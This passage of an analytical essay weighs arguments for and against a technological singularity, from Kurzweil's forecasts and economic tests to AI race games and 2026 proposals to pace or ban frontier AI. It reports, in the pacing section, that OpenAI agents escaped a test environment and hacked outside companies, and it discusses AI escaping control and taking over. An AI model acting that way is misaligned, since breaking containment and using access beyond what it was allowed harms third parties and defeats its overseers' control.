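His own forecasts have a mixed record. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors in a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. The largest processors then had about three billion, and ten years later Apple was selling one with 114 billion, made from two joined chips. He had also forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would reach a ceiling of 33%, though he said it would rise again once poorer countries had the infrastructure. More than two-thirds of the world's people are now online. His claim that American economic growth would be slower after 2013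 than before has held up better, at least when compared with growth in the decades after the Second World War.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later compared his milestones with what happened. Exponential growth would have required new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he says that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033. Someone else might count the smartphone or the revival of neural networks as milestones. Modis had already shown that the result depends heavily on who chooses the milestones, and this applies to his own test too.

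The only part of his criticism that holds up is that the law needs a new technology every time an old one stalls. Kurzweil can point to four successful transitions in computing, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a fifth. He concedes that the exponential growth must end eventually, though only long after the singularity.

The choice of trend matters too. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses him of leaving out technologies that broke his law. One trend he did include, processor clock speed, stalled at about the time the book came out. He can reply that computation kept getting cheaper. But if the law can be applied to another measure whenever one fails, it is hard to refute and so less useful for predicting the future.

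### Cheap computation and intelligence

If the hardware curve holds until 2045, we will have very fast computers but will still need to know what to run on them. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made this point in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported. They allowed that a singularity might come one day but doubted it would be soon.

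AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides Allen's argument into three routes to the missing software. Researchers could understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the first would take too long because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. He thought copying would run into the same trouble, since even a perfect scan doesn't explain how the parts behave. He also saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially, which weighed against building a mind from scratch. AI Impacts judged that he had given too little evidence to settle any of this, and that slow progress alone can't show that researchers will miss a particular date.

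In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book. His main counterargument was that the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain, with the same patterns repeated many times. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, but the genome that specifies its design holds only tens of millions of bytes once the repetition is removed.

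That limits how much information the design contains, but it doesn't make the design easy to understand. A few lines of code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them, and a genome needs a living cell and years of development to run. Kurzweil grants that the translation from genome to brain is not straightforward and that learning adds much more information.

Fifteen years later, neither man's view of the brain looks right. In 2006, Kurzweil expected scientists to understand how the brain's several hundred regions work within about twenty years, but they are still nowhere near doing so. Yet AI has advanced enormously, mostly because engineers trained large neural networks on vast amounts of data, with only loose inspiration from biology. Allen had thought that such software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and he expected little from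 the approach that worked. Cheap computation mattered more than he supposed, because learning algorithms could turn it into ability. This supports Kurzweil's timing more than his law, which concerns the price of computation and not how much intelligence a given amount will produce.

### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

People often cite Kurzweil's past forecasts as a reason to trust his predicted dates. He graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher then at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade them, and they judged fewer than half true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

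Both sets of forecasts came from the same 1999 book, so accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. Graders can reasonably disagree about vague predictions, and some of what Kurzweil predicted happened a few years late, which would matter little to someone asking whether a singularity will come at all. But 2045 was forty years away when he chose it, twice as far ahead as the forecasts that did so badly.

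### Nordhaus's tests

If technology is moving the economy towards a singularity along a smooth curve, economic statistics should show early signs. The economist William Nordhaus looked for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), which defines an economic singularity as a point after which rapid improvements in computing and AI make growth rise sharply. He argues that whether this happens depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour.

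Economists measure how easily firms can replace labour with capital using the elasticity of substitution. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus set it at 1.25, held the amount of labour constant and let technology make capital 10% more productive every year. An elasticity of 1.25 means that if labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms use nearly 13% more capital per worker. Their spending on capital then rises by about 2.4% relative to wages. Over many years, this shift moves nearly all income to the owners of capital, and growth accelerates although innovation never speeds up. With an elasticity below 1, spending would shift towards labour instead, and the shortage of workers would limit growth.

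Nordhaus derived six predictions about economic data from this model. In the first version of the paper, four failed, with the data moving in the opposite direction. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, describes two of the indicators. Under the model, productivity growth should have been accelerating, but it was slowing. Capital's share of income should have been heading towards 100%. According to the summary, Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100. Nordhaus (2021) published the final version of the paper in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, before the current boom in AI.

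The tests are stronger evidence against Kurzweil's singularity than against Vinge's. A steady, century-long trend like the one Kurzweil describes should affect productivity figures well before 2045, whereas the sudden break Vinge describes might not affect them until it was under way. But even gradual advances in the laboratory take time to appear in national statistics, because firms take years to reorganize around a new technology.

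### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Another extrapolated curve is about to reach its singularity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula in *Science* for the population of the world:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and the population grows without limit. Because the exponent, 0.99, is almost 1, this is nearly the p = 2 pattern, in which the population doubles each time the remaining time halves.

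The three researchers chose this shape because they supposed that a larger human population would get better at keeping itself alive, since people communicate and cooperate. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. The researchers fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. By their reckoning, Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within thirty years. They put the uncertainty in their own prediction at five and a half years.

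Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed the formula's other conditions: no nuclear war or similar disaster, a cooperative world society and an unlimited supply of food. The formula then matched United Nations estimates well for more than three decades.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
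| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Stuart Umpleby, who followed the forecast for years, published an article in 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It fell below the curve only towards the end of the century. For 7 October 2026, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, roughly 200 times the real number.

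But the population's growth rate fell below the formula's prediction long before the total did. The formula requires the annual growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and dropped below the required rate in the mid-1970s. Because the population was already larger than predicted, it stayed above the forecast for about another twenty years. Anyone who checked only the total would have kept confirming the forecast after the accelerating growth it depended on had stopped.

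*End of the world in 2026?* blames the failed population forecast on its missing assumption of finite resources. Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because of famine, though resource limits were a reasonable suspicion in 1960. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have a little over two now, as fewer children died young, more girls went to school and contraception spread. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a control mechanism to bring families down to just above two children. Some governments did intervene, China's most harshly, but much of the decline came from couples' own decisions.

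Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, which credits most of its ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, connects this to Kurzweil's trend. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, and more ideas made it possible to feed more people. Falling birth rates broke that loop. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, money could buy more research without a larger population, and the loop might start again.

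## The argument that there will be no explosion

AI could restart the loop between people and ideas only if each round of discoveries were large enough to support the next, harder one. Many sceptics doubt that the discoveries would be large enough. Others argue that intelligence by its nature cannot grow explosively, or that even if it did, society would take decades to absorb the results.

### Ideas get harder to find

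In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is how much each researcher adds to the growth rate. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that higher pay doesn't look like more research. They then divide growth by that count to get research productivity.

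"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell sharply in nearly every field it examined. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. By the paper's narrower count, research on corn seed grew about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields grew no faster than before. Each published clinical trial of cancer treatments was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one by 2006. A follow-up that Nintil describes found the same pattern outside the United States.

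Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that what counts as "harder" depends on the measure. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. But doubling the density of a chip with 3,500 transistors adds only 3,500, while doubling the density of one with 50 billion adds 50 billion, so the industry has become vastly more productive in transistors per researcher. Percentages are still the right measure for runaway growth, because the question is whether the doublings get closer together.

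Harder ideas slow progress only if the supply of researchers fails to keep up, and AI could change that supply. Training a scientist takes more than twenty years, but anyone with enough chips can copy a program in minutes. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. If AI systems did all the research and their number doubled whenever chip density did, the workforce would double while the work grew by only 14%. Each doubling would then take a little over half as long as the one before. Progress would keep accelerating until something else limited it, even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

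For the economy as a whole, the same calculation gives the opposite result. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. At 2% a year, income doubles in 35 years, and in that time research effort must grow more than sixfold. A research workforce that only doubled when income did would fall further short of the required effort with each doubling.

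So falling research productivity alone can't settle whether there will be an explosion. The answer depends on the ratio for AI research, which is hard to estimate, and on whether a shortage of researchers is the only constraint, since a million copies of a program would still need chips to run their experiments.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad uses these findings in a broader argument. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) targets the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim's defenders assume extraordinary growth and give little reason to expect it, though he does not say that such growth is physically impossible. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, so most of them assume hyperbolic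 growth. In the model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine's intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, so he leaves alone Chalmers's premise that people will build AI. His five objections concern what would happen after that:

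| Thorstad's objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | No single premise, but the burden of proof for Good's and Chalmers's conclusions |
| Good ideas become harder to find | Chalmers's thesis that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability, and Good's assumption that every machine can repeat the first one's success |
| One bottleneck can slow the whole process | Chalmers's "soon after", and Good's step from a machine that can design a successor to one that has it built |
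| Resources and physical laws set limits | Good's series of ever more intelligent machines, and Chalmers's premise that AI++ follows AI+ |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power | Chalmers's premise that AI+ soon follows AI, if developers get there by adding hardware |

As evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, he cites the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research. American regulators approved more than forty for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so a machine that took over the fishing would still face the harder ones that remain.

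That is true, but the argument about a larger workforce depends on the number of researchers growing faster than new ideas get harder to find. Thorstad himself says his claim is not about how much research AI systems could supply.

His point about bottlenecks is stronger. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. For AI, the slow part might be mining, building chip plants or generating electricity. A permanent bottleneck would rule out infinite growth and make it much harder to quickly build a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. But it would still allow an intelligence explosion in the more modest sense of years of progress in months, since work that runs ten times faster gets through a decade of progress in one year.

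Thorstad bases his claim about computing power on measurements by Neil Thompson and colleagues in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance improved only linearly. But chess and Go ratings use a scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected score, relative to the opponent's, by ten, so a linear gain in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody knows whether ratings or odds are closer to a measure of intelligence, if either is. This uncertainty weakens Thorstad's argument, but it is just as much a problem for the claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold.

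Thorstad is more persuasive when he argues that his opponents have offered little support for their own view. Chalmers's evidence for proportionate gains was the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one case from the first years of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design one.

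Bostrom calculates the speed of progress by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. In his model, growth is hyperbolic only if recalcitrance falls as the machine improves. He supports the claim that it falls with Moore's law, assuming that computing power kept doubling under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort rose 18-fold.

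That correction alone changes less than Thorstad supposes. Chip density rose about three millionfold over the same period, so the effort for each added transistor still fell enormously. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the growth exponent p would drop from 2 to about 1.8, still well above 1. Thorstad's better reply is that transistors are not intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he asks in what sense computers had become 33 million times more intelligent, a question Bostrom has to answer for his model to work.

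### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the view of intelligence as a quantity that can be increased. In his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he attributed the idea of an intelligence explosion to "a profound misunderstanding" of what intelligence is and how self-improving systems behave.

Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's main points. Chollet says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also says that our environment, rather than our brains, currently limits us, and that most human intelligence is in our civilization, outside our heads.

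If he is right, a machine whose surroundings stayed the same would soon stop gaining from a better brain. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview clip from AI Podcast, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it is typically not explosive, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

This challenges Good's first step, which assumes that one machine could have, on its own, the ability to surpass people in every intellectual activity. It also affects Chalmers's version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence", because Chollet's bottlenecks could break the link between programming and other abilities.

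Yudkowsky answered within days in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet had mocked the belief that intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural control over their environment. Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view.

Chollet could say that humans owe those powers to culture, and that someone who grew up alone in a forest would have few of them. But a chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't learn physics. The brain limits how much culture an individual can absorb, so a better brain might absorb more of it and add more to it.

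Yudkowsky also pointed to the game of Go, in which programs had recently improved very quickly without redesigning themselves. This is good evidence that machines can pass us suddenly, but Go is unusually well suited to fast improvement. A few rules describe the whole game, so a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything outside the computer.

Part of Chollet's argument is now outdated. A single language model can translate, write software and answer legal questions. If generality were an illusion, engineers would presumably have had to build a separate system for each task. In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The leading AI systems now solve nearly all of the first version.

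His point about civilization has also turned out to favor machines, because developers train language models on a large part of what people have written. A new model therefore starts with much of the culture that a person spends twenty years absorbing.

The argument about surroundings has held up better. Much of what organizations know is unwritten, and models can't learn from the results of experiments that nobody has run. According to Mindscape's summary of his later view, Chollet still thinks that language models will never be truly intelligent, but that other approaches might be.

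But bottlenecks need not be permanent. Chollet describes civilization as a self-improving system, and for most of history people kept finding ways around shortages of food and land.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable and still expect its effects on society to take decades. Their 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since both of those changed the world. They mean that AI will spread the way other powerful technologies have, in stages that run at different speeds:

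- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new habits, new kinds of organization and new laws.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that every stage has speed limits, and that a better model removes only the limits that come from the model itself.

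Electricity is the argument's main historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from electric power. The gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, changed how they hired and trained workers, and gave workers more freedom.

Safety concerns further slow the development and adoption of AI. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had used doctors' diagnoses to predict the disease. Hospitals and regulators want long trials because of errors like this. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades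 to improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, because their mistakes can kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor think popular accounts exaggerate how quickly people have adopted AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025, they reported in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

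These numbers are old for such a fast-moving subject, and we can't use them to predict how quickly people would adopt a much better system. But they show why counting users is a poor way to measure how much a technology has changed people's work.

Critics dispute both the measurements and the conclusions drawn from them. The main reply is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. It rejects six of the essay's claims, including slow diffusion and strict speed limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, adds that even a slow change can be unlike any that earlier technologies brought.

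Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, quoted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), complain that forecasters treat advanced AI as if it could magically dissolve human institutions.

The historical cases also leave out the places where AI might spread fastest. An AI company needs no regulator's approval to use its newest model in its own research, and its staff are about as willing as anyone to adopt it. Armed forces might also move quickly if they feared a rival, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves a large gap when applying their argument to the balance of power.

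Their view of superintelligence is more radical than their view of adoption. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and say that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people owe most of their power to tools and that AI is another tool, so there is no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI.

They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction is narrow. An AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute it, because people often give to charity willingly.

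Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter replied that its claim was about trained forecasters with simple computer tools, not unaided brains, and that these forecasters already get nearly all the accuracy the data allow. This is a fair answer on forecasting.

This argument works less well against superintelligence in general. If people can always use the AI they are competing against, they can hardly lose, even when they contribute nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this is roughly true of chess, where a human partner can do little better than accept the computer's moves. They expect few other tasks to become like chess, but if many do, people will have superintelligent tools whose work they can't improve or check. The argument also doesn't carry over to competition between countries, because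 a country can't count on having access to its rival's AI.

They also doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the machine. AI research has its own obstacles. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and a study by Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields where more papers are published. A vast workforce of AI systems doing research might make this concentration worse, particularly if they were all copies of one system.

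In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. Evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is therefore also a test of their position.

### What each argument denies

Chollet rejects an intelligence explosion outright because of what he thinks intelligence is. Thorstad also rejects it, but he bases his view on the evidence, so a good argument for sustained growth should change his mind.

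Falling research productivity would slow an intelligence explosion but would not by itself rule one out. Each advance takes more research effort, but advances could still come faster and faster if the number of AI researchers grew quickly enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is a reason to expect only a delay in AI's effects, and they say it would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In that case, runaway improvement could happen inside a few companies years before it changed most people's lives, and governments would have those years to respond.

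## The argument that people can still decide

A few years' warning would help governments only if they could still change the outcome. Many people who take a runaway seriously think governments could. They see superintelligence as inevitable at most in the weak sense that it will probably come unless people act together to stop it. Some want AI to advance more slowly, others want to ban superintelligence, and some think talk of inevitability mainly helps the companies trying to build it.

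### Who gains from talk of inevitability

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that choices about funding, attention and legitimacy have "manufactured" the inevitability of superintelligence. In his account, executives announce that human-level AI will arrive within five to twenty years, which is close enough to justify huge investments now and distant enough to postpone accountability. Investors and researchers then turn to the kind of AI that seems to be the future, and governments hold back from regulating their own companies. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff, and if the forecast comes true, it will be because it attracted those resources.

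This is a useful answer to Kurzweil. A trend that depends on continued spending can look like a law of nature if people keep spending because they believe it is one. But spending money on a goal doesn't guarantee reaching it. O'Sullivan himself points out that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and their confidence didn't produce it.

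Most of his evidence concerns motives, but people can gain from a belief whether or not it is true. He also thinks warnings of catastrophe serve the same companies by making their leaders look like indispensable guardians. If racing to build AI and asking for restraint both count as bids for power, it is hard to say what an executive could do that would count against the theory.

O'Sullivan wants workers to have a say in how software manages them, and citizens' assemblies to decide on uses such as facial recognition. He also suggests publicly owning some computing resources, requiring proof of safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. None of these proposals depends on whether superintelligence is possible.

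### The race as a game

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that advanced AI could be disastrous but doubts that competition forces anyone to build it. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

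She also thinks the idea of a race is "stickier" than the incentives justify. People expect the other side to race, so they race too. Her simple games show when racing would be rational.

In Vinge's case, the advantage of building advanced AI always tempts some competitor. Suppose two states, A and B, each have ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a state that builds alone takes everything the other has. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

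| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| A builds | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. So A should build either way, and so should B, even though both would do better if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A does best by building even when it is certain that B won't. In an ordinary arms race, the threat of retaliation in later rounds can help, but a state that has lost everything can't retaliate.

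Now suppose that whenever anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that the system escapes control and destroys everything both states have.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A state that builds alone still gives up one unit, but now has an even chance of gaining or losing ten, so its average payoff is −1. If both states build, each gives up one unit and has an even chance of losing ten more, for an average payoff of −6. A state that holds back while the other builds loses ten, either to the machine or to its rival.

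The answer changes because the lone builder's payoff falls from +9 to −1. Holding back together is worth 0, so neither state now wants to build alone. If both build, each state's payoff falls from −1 to −6. That makes a race worse, but a state should still build if the other does, because −6 is better than the −10 it would get by holding back alone. Each state should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do, which makes both mutual restraint and a race stable.

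Trust matters in this second game. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that B will too. If the chance of disaster were 60%, a little over 50% confidence would be enough. So inspections that catch most cheating might be good enough if the danger is large.

With a chance of disaster d, the lone builder's average payoff is:

−1 + 10(1 − d) − 10d = 9 − 20d

This is positive when d is below 45%, in which case building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 45% and 90%, each state does best by copying the other. Above 90%, holding back is best even if the rival builds.

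Few experts put the danger near 45%. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and Common Dreams reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance at 10–20%. At 10%, the lone builder in this game expects to gain seven units, which seems to support Vinge's argument.

But the 45% threshold assumes that extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 8%. Grace says that her payoffs are made up, so we can't use the games to determine whether the United States and China are in a race. The games do show that any disagreement between her and the two governments would have to be about how likely a disaster is and how much worse it would be than defeat.

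Builders also have to see the danger in their own systems. If each government thinks its own engineers are careful and its rival's are reckless, both will play the first game, with even more reason to win. And the harm has to fall on the builder. A company whose agents break into strangers' computers bears only part of the damage, so it still has an incentive to race unless the law makes it liable for the rest.

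Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that an AI race differs from a conventional arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. Vinge's argument about rivals leaves this out, although he also thought a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool.

In a more elaborate model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed. She supposes that an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, that the rival puts no effort into safety, and that half the benefit of any safety work reaches the rival too. Under these and her other assumptions, the best response is to put all effort into safety and give up any chance of finishing first. The result depends on the rival using the safety research, and Grace doubts that the model is very good. Still, racing isn't automatically the best response to a rival who races.

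### Asking for the means to slow down

People at the leading AI companies made a version of this argument in July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman then said that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

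A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

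The letter had more than 1,300 signatures when Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, analysed it. Their analysis, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. Fist and Khan find the first two uncertain but still recommend preparing, because the preparations they favour would do little harm if the fears proved wrong.

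Pacing differs from a pause, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Daniel Eth's comparison with a car. A pause means braking, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles per hour to 10,000.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had earlier sounded more fatalistic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", Quartz reported. By September, he wanted to control how fast powerful AI arrived. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

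He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
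3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the second game, the evaluators would supply the confidence that each side needs before it can afford to hold back.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for a law that includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The government could also block the training of models whose capabilities passed set thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

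He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first. "Undesirable" is a judgment about the downsides, but "infeasible" is hard to reconcile with his plan. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would have to know what a company's researchers were using a model for. It would probably be easier to see whether the company was training a new model at all.

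Mowshowitz makes a different complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei thinks that Anthropic can pull its competitors towards better safety practices, and that it can do so most effectively by staying ahead of them. Mowshowitz replies that racing to stay ahead also pushes them to race.

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was "arriving", but criticised colleagues for the "lazy" belief that it was inevitable and that the only problem was making it safe, as reported in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He said the industry would probably have to leave its "default path" for people to keep control. In a follow-up quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and endorsed Mark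 Zuckerberg's call for companies to use most of their computing power to serve people rather than for recursive self-improvement.

These statements are consistent if "arriving" is a forecast of what happens by default. But Wang doesn't say what the different path is, apart from the division of computing power, which he credits to Zuckerberg. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he also doesn't say whether Meta is on the default path. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told his followers that the obvious alternative was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China.

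### Prohibition

A group of scientists, religious leaders, politicians and artists had already asked for something close to that. Their October 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The ban would not cover other kinds of AI.

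*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that the organizers' own polling found 64% of people agreed and 5% preferred the status quo. The signatories don't say how to measure either condition, or how to tell that a system in development is about to become superintelligent. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the government had safety rules in place.

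Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want a much stricter ban. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders. They ask for a worldwide treaty that stops the research and puts the most powerful chips under international monitoring.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, building superintelligence is a mistake even when a rival builds it. Grace compares this to how the whole world avoids eating sand without needing a treaty, because nobody who understands the consequences wants to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares still want a treaty because many people who could build AI don't share their estimate of the danger.

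Their demand also has to be worldwide. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's earlier argument that five others would gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leader. He thought that if only the most careful companies stopped, they would merely delay the disaster. Grace replies that people tend to treat any temporary delay as worthless. A one-year delay gives eight billion people another year to do safety research, change their minds or reach an agreement, and only a tiny fraction of them would have to use it well.

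### Verification, delay and power

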